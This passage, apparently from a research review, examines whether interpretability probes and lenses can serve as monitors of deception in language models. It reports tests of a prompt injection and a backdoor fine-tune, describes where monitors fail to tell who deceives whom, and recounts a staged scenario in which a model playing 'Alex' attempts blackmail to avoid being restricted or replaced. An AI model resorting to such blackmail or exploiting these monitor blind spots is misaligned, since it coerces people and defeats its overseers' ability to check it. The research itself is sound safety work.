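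| Template | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Story | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, with injection | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Story, with injection | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish story, with injection | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish story, with backdoor | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Much of the loss on stories came from errors in identifying the words rather than in matching them to their owners. The four domain probes found exactly the right words in 99% of the English stories for names, 92% for countries, 88% for occupations and 85% for foods. If their errors were independent, all four would be right in 68% of stories, so even perfect matching would have scored only about 68%, compared with the 55% the tool achieved. The same calculation for Spanish gives 35%, compared with an actual 26%. Matching still mattered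 a great deal. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, overlap on the template texts fell to 0.33, about the score expected from identifying every word correctly and choosing its owner by coin toss.

In the injection tests, the text began with "Always answer the opposite." The model's answers became mostly wrong, while the decoded statements hardly changed. For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. It then answered none of them correctly, but the probes still reached an overlap of 0.68. The facts had become harder to decode, though, since the share of texts with all six statements decoded correctly fell from 26% to 9%.

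These are real cases of a model representing the facts and answering otherwise, but they are fairly easy for the probes. A model that always answers the opposite has to keep track of the right answer to avoid it, and the backdoor training changed answers to questions, which come after the text the probes read. Neither test involved an attack designed to fool the probes.

Gender stereotypes affected the probes as well as the model's answers. When the text stated a gender that went against the stereotype for an occupation, the model named the right gender in about 56% of cases and the similarity score identified it in about 83%, according to Dai and colleagues' estimates from the original bar charts. When the text agreed with the stereotype, the figures were 100% and 93%. The stereotype evidently influences the binding itself, so a monitor that reads the binding will have some of the same error.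 Dai and colleagues' own map of entities and relations did better on the cases that went against the stereotype, although they had fitted it to texts with the same template.

### What the statements leave out

The domain probes can output only the words on their lists, so a country outside the 16 produces either nothing or the name of a different country. The tool also never detects the relation itself. It assigns LivesIn because the word is a country, so a story in which Carol had fled Italy would presumably still yield LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

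Word order also causes errors. Feng and colleagues tested the probes on texts that introduce Alice and Bob as friends, then give the home country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both statements right in 44% of these texts, compared with 25% for random matching and 0% for matching by order of mention. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person, and a rule against this raised accuracy to 76%. So the subspace partly encodes order and partly encodes which country belongs to which person, as the ordering direction in earlier work would suggest. Long descriptions between a name and its country did not reduce accuracy.

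When the text mentions three people, the similarity score doesn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swapping their tags works. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the 50 dimensions are unrelated to binding. This version of the tool probably couldn't handle a conversation between a user, a model, two subagents and a client.

Facts that change are also a problem, because the probes match tags where the words first appear. Tang and colleagues found no consistent updated representation in the larger Llama-3.1-70B either, and Feng and colleagues leave changes of state to future work.

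The main difficulty for the deception example is that the score is symmetric, so $d(s,t) = d(t,s)$. This is harmless for LivesIn, since only one of the two words can be a country. But a model and a user can each deceive the other, so in "the model deceives the user", a high similarity between "model" and "user" would show that they are linked but not who deceives whom. A monitor also needs to detect each party's role.

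The statements also don't include stance. The probes decode what is written about Carol, and a version with more relations might decode the same statement, Deceives(model, user), from a novel, an accusation or a plan.

### Spider, legs and eight

Unlike propositional probes, the J-lens covers every word in the vocabulary, but it doesn't show how the words it outputs are connected. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts are bound together. The paper describes it as plausible that the model assigns them roles or relations that the lens can't display.

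Dawlah and colleagues tested one such structure, the roles of agent and patient, in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last has been tuned to follow instructions. They wrote families of four sentences that independently vary one person's role and whether that person comes first or second. After each sentence, the model completes an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?" The table shows one family, with the log-odds $\ln\big(P(\text{doctor})/P(\text{lawyer})\big)$ of the answer. A positive value means the model favors "doctor" over "lawyer".

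| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The sign follows the role in both orders, so the model understands all four sentences. If role and order were not crossed, a probe could score well just by detecting who comes first. The main set used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four grammatical constructions, with 50 families for each combination, for a total of 600 families of four sentences, or 2,400 sentences, per model.

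### Decoding roles from the J-space

To extract the J-space part of an activation, Dawlah and colleagues picked the lens direction that matched it best, then the one that best matched what was left over, and so on up to 16 directions, each with a positive weight. They trained linear probes to predict the role from this part, from the remainder, from the full activation, and from the activation's projection onto 16 random directions. All activations came from one layer about three-quarters of the way up the model. These are the accuracies at the last token of the sentence, where guessing gives 0.5:

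| Model | Full residual stream | Remainder after removing the J-space part | Random directions | J-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Almost all the readable information about roles is outside the J-space part. Sixteen random directions preserve slightly more of it than the J-space part does. The random directions are an imperfect control because they stay the same for every sentence while the lens directions change with each activation, which may make the J-space part harder for a fixed probe to use. But the gap between about 0.58 and 0.98 is much too large to depend on this control. Probes that could multiply entries together, as tensor products require, didn't help.

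The high scores for the full stream are less impressive than they look, because the probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the last token fell to 0.283 for the full stream and 0.320 for the J-space part. Guessing would have scored 0.5, so whatever the probes had learned from the first two pairs tended to give the wrong answer for the third. The J-space figure was the same in all three models, which suggests that it reflects the sentences or the procedure more than anything in the models. Dawlah and colleagues also blame the probing setup, but don't identify the fault.

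In their methods section, they describe this transfer to an unseen pair as their cross-validation of the probes, but they made accuracy within pairs the primary result because of the inversion. That choice is reasonable, but it changes what the result means. A probe that scores 0.98 within pairs may have learned to tell whether the doctor or the nurse is the agent without learning what agents have in common. A monitor would then need new training examples for each new pair of parties. Some of the checks on the J-space result have the same problem. On Gemma-3-12B, for instance, the random directions scored between 0.313 and 0.330 across five draws, which is stable but below chance.

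Transfer worked a little better at the token for the person whose role was in question, with scores of 0.594 to 0.644 for the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space part. However, a model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "doctor" are identical in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". No probe could exceed 75% on the family in the table, because in half of its sentences the role is not yet determined at that token. Given that limit, the full stream's modest scores suggest some general representation of roles, while the J-space part shows none.

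### Whether anything had asked for the roles

In Dawlah and colleagues' tests, the question about who treated whom comes after the sentence, so the activations that the probes read can't depend on it. This matters because what enters the J-space depends on the task.

One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after two questions. When asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens's list. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the list at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammatical category both times but put its name into the J-space only when it had to report the category.

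Anthropic reports that Claude still used correct grammar when researchers prevented it from using its J-space. Working out who treated whom in a short sentence is probably just as automatic, so the low decoding scores are to be expected for roles that nobody has asked about. The scores don't show whether roles enter the J-space when the model has to reason about them, for example while working out which of two parties has lied to the other. Putting the question before the sentence would be a simple way to test this.

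This is only partly reassuring for monitoring, because a model that deceives someone during a familiar task might not reason about who is deceiving whom either.

### Pushing the answer

A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use, so Dawlah and colleagues also pushed the activations along a fitted direction and measured how the answers changed.

A push that merely makes the model more inclined to say "doctor" raises the log-odds in all four sentences. One that changes who the model takes to be the agent should have more effect where the doctor isn't already the agent. In the family above, the average log-odds is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap $G_0$ of 10.25. The binding score compares this with the gap after a push towards agent, $G_+$, and after a push towards patient, $G_-$:

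$$\text{score} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(G_+ - G_0) + (G_- - G_0)\big]$$

If both pushes shift all the sentences equally, the score is zero. If the push towards agent raises the patient average to 3 and does not change the agent average, the gap shrinks to 5.56. If the opposite push also shrinks the gap by a similar amount, the score is 4.69.

The pushes moved the answers in both Gemma models. In Gemma-3-12B, they shifted the log-odds by +0.94 in one direction and −0.99 in the other, while a random push had almost no effect. But the binding scores were close to zero and no better than the controls. At the strongest push in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for a push along the direction of someone not in the sentence. Qwen3.6-27B showed neither effect.

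Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the J-space has directions that steer what the model reports about roles but not the representation it uses to assign them. Their steering experiment only weakly supports either half of this conclusion. They calculated which change to the activation would most favour one person's name, such as "doctor", as the answer, averaging over sentences in which that person was the agent and sentences in which they were the patient. The resulting direction unsurprisingly makes the model say "doctor", and there was little reason to expect it to change roles. The calculation also used the whole activation, so the direction need not lie in the J-space.

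A separate check on the editing failed. Exchanging the lens directions for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should have made the model favour the other name. The probability of that name rose by only 0.0001 to 0.0048 across the three models, far below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.05. Similar exchanges had worked in Claude, where replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs the model gave in its answer. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single token at a single layer, which may have been too little. They acknowledge that the steering result could therefore mean either that the direction has nothing to do with binding or that the edit was too weak to affect it. They propose copying in the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed, which would show how much an edit at that position can achieve.

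### Deleting the J-space part

The ablation experiment removed the part of the activation that lay along its ten most active lens directions. To check that any damage was specific to binding, the researchers also asked the model which of the two people matched a professional cue. They calculated the deficit as the proportional fall in the model's average log-odds margin on the question about roles minus the proportional fall on this recall task. A 30% fall for roles and a 2% fall for recall would give a deficit of 0.28.

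| Model | Token edited | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Person | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Last | 0.790 | 0.792 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Person | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Last | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Person | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
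| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Last | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Dawlah and colleagues count one result as positive, the deficit of 0.275 in Gemma-3-27B-IT. The result is solid, since recall accuracy held at 0.920, removing random directions had almost no effect, and the deficit reappeared with two other versions of the lens. It is in some tension with their conclusion that the J-space plays no part in assigning roles, and they accept that it may play one in some models.

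They set aside the nearly identical deficit in Gemma-3-12B because recall also got worse and the comparison failed their rule that the two tasks be equally difficult. Random directions also did some damage in that model, so the evidence is weaker. Still, they say the result in Gemma-3-27B-IT could be due to its size or its instruction tuning, and Gemma-3-12B is smaller and not instruction-tuned. If its deficit is real, neither the larger size nor instruction tuning is necessary, and the difference may be between the Gemma and Qwen families.

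A deficit doesn't mean that the deleted part contained the role. In sentences that begin "The doctor", the role is still undecided at that token, so the deletion must have removed something else that the model uses later, perhaps part of the doctor's identity or tag. That would explain why the J-space part can matter for answers about roles even though a probe can't read a role from it, and why deleting it at the end of the sentence does no harm.

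### What survives for a monitor

These objections don't apply to the decoding gap, which doesn't depend on an edit working and appears in all three models. When a model reads that one person did something to another, a probe can recover little about who did it from the 16 strongest lens directions at the end of the sentence. It can recover a lot from the full activation, at least for pairs of people it has seen. An operator therefore shouldn't expect to tell who deceived whom from a short J-lens list.

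The loss may come from shortening the list. The lens has more directions than the activation has dimensions, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that together these directions may span the whole space. If so, the scores for the entire vocabulary would preserve the roles, but a person couldn't identify the roles by reading the scores. A classifier trained on all the scores would be an ordinary probe in different coordinates.

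It is less clear that the gap extends to the cases that worry people. The study is motivated by the example "The model plans to deceive the user", but all its test sentences are simple English statements about third parties rather than the model. Two of the three models were not trained as assistants, and according to Anthropic's experiments, that training gives the J-space the assistant's point of view. A model's representation of its own part in an action could differ from its representation of a doctor's. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that realistic monitoring remains untested.

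*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's invitation, predicts that the lens will be useful in limited ways, such as suggesting hypotheses during an audit. The evidence on roles is consistent with this. Finding "deceive" in a J-lens list is a reason to examine the full activations, but the tools for doing so are incomplete. A probe for agent and patient works on familiar pairs but has not yet transferred reliably to new ones. Propositional probes can match words in new combinations, but their score is symmetric, so it doesn't show who is deceiving whom.

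## Whose state it is: the model's, the user's or a character's

The holder of a plan to deceive can differ while the concept and the stance stay the same. Suppose a model reads a company's emails and finds a plan to overcharge a client. The concept is fraud and the stance is attribution whether the plan is a contractor's or the user's. But the user may need a warning if the plan is the contractor's, and may be about to ask for help with the fraud if the plan is their own.

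The holder of a state can also change in text that the model writes itself. "I'll move the money before anyone looks" expresses an intention both in a thriller, where it is the thief's, and in an accounting agent's notes on its next step.

Emotions make a good test case because everyone in a conversation can have one, and researchers can write dialogues with any combination of them.

### Emotion vectors from stories

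Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, without taking a position on whether it feels any. For each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said or thought.

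The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to account for half the variation in those dialogues.

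This procedure does not distinguish whose emotion it is, and the vectors respond to emotions in anybody. In one version of the staged blackmail scenario, the model plays an assistant called Alex, whose capabilities an executive named Kyle is about to restrict. The "desperate" vector rises sharply where Kyle begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. It is also high later, when the model, as Alex, reasons towards blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using such vectors as real-time monitors for desperation or anger. A monitor based only on the "desperate" score might raise an alarm at both points.

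The position in the text where a reading is taken helps to resolve such cases. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply, such as a message from someone nervous about AI. Scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

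The vectors' activity can also change when a text switches between people. In 16 texts, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When the text returned to one person, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. The model therefore ties emotions to people and retrieves them when they are relevant, much as it does with countries and boxes.

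But the turn in which an emotion vector activates doesn't reliably show whose emotion it represents. In one prompt, a cheerful user says they took Tylenol and asks for more. When the stated dose is 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" vector is more active in later layers while the model is still reading the user's words. The user has expressed no terror, so Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's assessment of the situation.

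### Present speaker and other speaker

To separate who has an emotion from whose turn it is, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn they were reading. For fear, one vector came from the human's turns in dialogues where the human was afraid, and another from the assistant's turns in those same dialogues. The other two came from the human's and the assistant's turns in dialogues where the assistant was afraid.

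The vector for the human's fear on the human's turn turned out to be very similar to the one for the assistant's fear on the assistant's turn. Both indicate that whoever is speaking is afraid. The other two vectors were also similar to each other and indicate that the other speaker is afraid. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were almost at right angles. This gives a simple rule for reading them:

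| Active direction | On the user's turn | On the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Present speaker afraid | The user is afraid | The assistant is afraid |
| Other speaker afraid | The assistant is afraid | The user is afraid |

Neither direction is specific to the Assistant. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got highly similar vectors. The vectors from the stories were closer to the present-speaker set.

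When a model represents the present speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, averaging activations over a whole conversation can erase the information about whose emotion it is. Let "present speaker afraid" be $(1,0)$ and "other speaker afraid" be $(0,1)$, and suppose the user and the assistant each take one turn of equal length. If only the user is afraid, the activations are $(1,0)$ on the user's turn and $(0,1)$ on the assistant's. If only the assistant is afraid, they are $(0,1)$ and then $(1,0)$. The average is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ in both cases, so no probe on this average can distinguish the two cases. Averaging each speaker's turns separately avoids the problem.

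In practice, the vectors for the other speaker's emotions also seem to contain the present speaker's reaction. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the vector for an angry human to the model's activations after a plain greeting, the model apologised for an inconvenience nobody had mentioned. With the vector for a frightened human, it offered reassurance. The vector for the other speaker's anger has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with the vector for the present speaker's guilt. If the vector for the user's anger is active at a strength of 3, a detector for the assistant's own guilt would pick up about 1 from it, so angry users could cause false alarms.

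Some of this overlap may come from the dialogues, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. It may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a plausible pair, such as anger and contrition. The researchers note that such a bias could itself reflect the model's predictions of how people react.

### The search for a lasting emotion

All these vectors show which emotion matters at a given point in the text. A monitor would ideally find something steadier, such as a record of the Assistant's emotion that stays active even when the conversation is about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one by training a probe to choose among 15 emotions. Each training text began by stating how a character felt, and the probe then read the activations on that character's own words. On texts held back from training, where guessing would score 0.067, the probe did well:

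| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hides it and shows a different one | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story in which characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe was only weakly active on a large collection of natural documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training texts.

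The scores in the table fit this suspicion. Accuracy was by far the lowest for the neutral topics, where the researchers put the statement of the emotion in front of existing dialogues, so the dialogue's wording couldn't depend on it. In the other four scenarios, a model was given the emotion and wrote the character's lines, so the wording may contain traces of the emotion even when the instructions were to hide it. Accuracy on the neutral topics was still well above chance, though, so the activations may hold some information about an emotion that the text stated earlier.

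A lasting record could also exist in a form that a linear probe can't read. Or the model might not need one, because attention can retrieve the earlier statement when the emotion becomes relevant, as it seems to do when the model is tracking which objects are in which boxes.

The researchers derived another set of vectors from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and showed another. They conclude that these vectors represent the act of not showing an emotion that the situation would lead one to expect, rather than a hidden emotion. The "anger deflection" vector was active while the model, as Alex, wrote a politely worded blackmail email, and the ordinary "angry" vector was much less active. However, adding such vectors to the activations had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed anyone, which does not fit the idea that Alex was secretly angry. When the researchers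 added the sadness version to a scene about a bereaved man, he said he was fine.

### Slots for the current and the previous entity

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a similar arrangement for character traits in a different model, Qwen3-32B. Their texts describe eight people in four sentences each, and each description suggests one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "patient", without naming it. They tested whether the activations at one token could hold the traits of more than one person.

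A single ordinary probe isn't suited to this, because the model might encode "tall" in one direction while the text describes Alice and in another once it has moved on to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several linear classifiers, which they call slots, along with a router for each person that decides which slots to use. For person $e$ at token $t$, with $K$ slots, the probe computes

$$\alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t), \qquad z_{k,t} = W_k^\top h_t, \qquad p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Big)$$

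The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Slot $k$ gives every trait a score, $z_{k,t}$. The router $R_e$ weights the slots, and $p_{e,t}$ is the resulting probability of each trait. The people share the same slots, so only their routers differ.

Suppose a model with two slots and two traits reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At the end of Bob's sentence, slot 1 gives scores of 0 for "tall" and 4 for "cool", and slot 2 gives the reverse. If Alice's router puts a weight of 0.1 on slot 1 and 0.9 on slot 2, her combined scores are 3.6 for "tall" and 0.4 for "cool", which makes "tall" 96% likely. Bob's router has the opposite weights, so the same activation makes "cool" 96% likely for him.

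With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of traits correctly across all people and positions, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. One slot specialised in the person the text was currently describing, whose trait the probe recovered almost perfectly, and another in the person just before. The weights of these two slots were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.11), so the slots read different directions. Accuracy fell for people further back, except for the first person in the list.

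In another experiment, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Here too, the slots depended on whose turn it was. The user's character was in the current-entity slot during the user's turn and in the prior-entity slot during the assistant's next turn. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier, so it held the assistant's characters on the assistant's turns and the user's on the user's turns. Bogdan and Lindsey found no slot that always belonged to the user or to the assistant, although the user's characters remained slightly easier to read in later turns.

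The result was the same when the user and the assistant each described themselves. This shows that writing "I" in the assistant's turn doesn't create a special slot. It reveals less about states that a model forms on its own while it works, because the researchers supplied the assistant's self-description, using the same texts as for the fictional characters.

### What the model does with the previous entity

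The model seems to use the prior-entity slot for only some purposes. Bogdan and Lindsey asked it whether anyone in a list was tall. Copying in the activations at Alice's tokens from a text in which she was tall made the model more likely to say yes. Copying in those at the next person's tokens, from which a probe can also read Alice's trait, had virtually no effect. The same was true when they asked for the name of the tall person. But the slot did influence answers about who came after Alice and whether two neighbours in the list had opposite traits.

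A trait that a monitor reads at Bob's tokens may therefore be Alice's. Sparse autoencoder features can be mislabeled in the same way. For example, a feature for "the previous person was dishonest" might get a label that describes what the next person is doing.

Sometimes a model has to connect a single word with two people. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the sentences "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", followed by a question such as what Bob prepares. A model that reads from left to right has to connect "food" with both people at or after that word. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly got it wrong. A model can reach 75% accuracy by keeping one connection per object and guessing the other, so even that score would not show that it had made both connections.

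Most models were almost perfect when the text spread the same facts over four sentences. They also did much better when the people came after the object, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable on the original sentences, but nobody has established how they do it. They might combine each person and their action into one vector, keep them in separate slots, or spread the two pairings over neighbouring tokens.

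The sentence "The contractor plans and the user suspects fraud" describes two people with different attitudes toward fraud. If a model confuses who plans it with who suspects it, even a monitor that reads the model's activations perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

### The Assistant's reactions on the user's words

The J-lens gives a different impression of the Assistant's place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a finished Claude model with its base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to be an assistant. Both models processed the Tylenol message. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the finished model's list contained "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's list had "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

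The researchers tested this further with nine prompts. In each, the user mentioned a recent death in passing while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The researchers tracked the ranks of "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". Both models expressed similar sympathy in their replies, and these words ranked high in both while they replied. In the finished model, the words also tended to rank high during the user's message, while in the base model they mostly did so only after its own turn had begun.

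The researchers suggest this happens because a finished assistant, unlike a base model, no longer needs to predict what the user will write, so training can use those positions to represent the Assistant's own thoughts. Some of the effect may be early preparation of the reply, since "sorry" and "loss" are words that begin a condolence. "Dangerous" is harder to explain this way, although it could also appear in the reply.

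The Assistant's reactions can also differ from the words in its own turn. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply using the option it had not preferred. Right after this opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens list, much more strongly than in the base model or after an opening with the preferred option. The model still argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases. A monitor that treated every statement in the assistant's turn as the model's own view would misread these replies.

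### Whether the findings conflict

The emotion and slot studies found no directions reserved for the Assistant, but the J-lens shows the Assistant's point of view even on the user's words. These findings may be compatible, because the first two studies examined which directions the model uses for a state, while the J-lens comparison examined what the model represents at each position. A model could use the same direction for danger no matter who notices it, and training could still make that direction usually represent the Assistant's judgement of danger.

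Sofroniew and colleagues found some evidence for this when they applied the same emotion vectors to Sonnet 4.5 before and after its training as an assistant. The two versions had broadly similar scores, but training made vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The vectors apparently stayed useful after training. However, the researchers assumed that each vector kept its meaning, so the comparison could not have revealed a new direction specific to the Assistant.

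The Tylenol message is still a problem for the rule about present and other speakers. The "terrified" vector came from the stories, which places it closer to the present-speaker vectors. Its rise on the user's turn should therefore mean that the user is terrified, but the user is delighted. The rule describes averages over many dialogues, and at any one token the Assistant's reaction may be mixed with the user's emotion.

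I think the studies give different impressions mainly because the "assistant" in the first two was largely scripted. In the emotion dialogues, a model wrote lines for an AI with a randomly chosen emotion, such as jealousy or boredom. In the slot study, the assistant recited a prepared description. In both cases the assistant was in effect one more character, so it is not surprising that the model represented it like the others. The J-lens comparison covered reactions that the model had formed itself. Researchers could settle the matter by applying the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors to conversations in which the model writes its own replies, and checking whether the Assistant's emotions then have a direction of their own. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that they may have missed such a direction.

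### When the model speaks as someone else

For now, an operator has to interpret each score together with the turn in which it occurs. The monitor should identify the turn from the chat software's records, because a model's internal representation of who wrote a passage can depend more on the passage's style than on its role label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

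Knowing whose turn a vector is active on prevents some mistakes, such as attributing Kyle's desperation in an email to the assistant, but not all. When a user announced a plan to commit suicide, the "desperate" vector was intensely active on both the message and the reply, and most active where the model urged the user to call a crisis line. The high score on the assistant's turn presumably reflected the urgency of the situation, so an operator would be wrong to take it as a sign that the model was about to do something reckless.

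Fiction is harder still because the present speaker can change within a single turn. Sofroniew and colleagues also presented their dialogues between Person 1 and Person 2 as a story that the Assistant tells at a user's request, and the vectors were again highly similar to the original ones. So "present speaker afraid" can refer to different characters in different lines of the story, even though the chat software assigns every line to the Assistant.

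In another transcript, a user asked for a monologue by a fictional AI that had developed its own goals, such as self-preservation. The "guilty" vector was active throughout, and most active where the character admitted to scheming around its purpose. The vector could reflect the character's guilt, or it could reflect the Assistant's moral judgement of the character, much as "terrified" reflected a judgement about the overdose. Neither would mean that the model was scheming, but a monitor for guilt would give the same kind of score if the model had admitted to scheming of its own.

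There may be no sharp line between the model's states and a character's. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the Assistant as a character that the model has learned to write, and in the blackmail scenario, the model is playing Alex. They tested the "desperate" vector in a variant where the company is about to replace Alex. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released one too often recognises the scenario as a test. Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the vector at 5% of the activations' usual length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Even if the desperation was only Alex's, it made the model more likely to send the threat. A thief's desperation in a thriller might activate the same vector but affect only the text of the story.

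## Information that is present and information that is used

Adding the "desperate" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations made it attempt blackmail more often. That is better evidence than a high score for desperation would have been, because a score alone can't show whether the model does anything with the information. Someone who reads a concept from a model's activations might be making any of these claims:

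1. The concept is decodable: a probe or lens can recover it from the activations.
2. The model uses it: the output would be different without it.
3. The model uses it for a particular purpose: it feeds one later computation, such as declining a request, and not another, such as carrying the request out.

Suppose a probe detects the concept of fraud while a model goes through a supplier's invoices. The concept may be left over from an email the model has read and have no effect. It may lead the model to warn the user, or help it forge an invoice. The probe's score could be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the concept's causal role.

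### What counts as a representation

In machine learning, people often call any internal state of a network a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science for a stricter definition. In it, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property on a given input.

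It matters that a representation can be wrong, because representations should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A model may similarly mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. A monitor that then reports "harm" correctly describes the model's state, even though the request is harmless.

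Testing for use takes an intervention. Harding's proposal is to edit the activation $h$ so that it carries less information about the property but is otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model does worse at the task. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An edit $a$ qualifies if it makes every plausible probe $g$ less certain:

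$$H\big(g(a(h))\big) > H\big(g(h)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_z p_z \log_2 p_z$$

If a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "harmful" and 0.1 to "harmless", its output has an entropy $H$ of 0.47 bits. If the edit changes both probabilities to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. Plausible probes might be linear ones that are no larger than necessary, but Harding leaves the full list open.

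Keeping everything else unchanged is just as hard. To fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves", a model may need both the information that "man" is singular and the information that it is the subject. If an edit meant to remove only the nouns' grammatical number also damaged the information about which noun is the subject, the model would fail because of that unintended damage.

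On Harding's account, whether a model uses information depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes explanations less general, although it accepts the restriction for Harding's purposes. The restriction is an advantage for monitoring, because an operator wants to know whether the model is using the concept of fraud to commit fraud or to decline to. The same information can matter for one task and not for another, as with the slot that holds the previous person's traits, which affected some of a model's answers and not others.

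### How little decoding shows

Even before today's chatbots, researchers worried that a model might not use the information a probe can decode from it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) started from a more basic concern that a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time, then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label.

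A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more flexible probe was almost as good at memorising random labels as at predicting parts of speech, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo.

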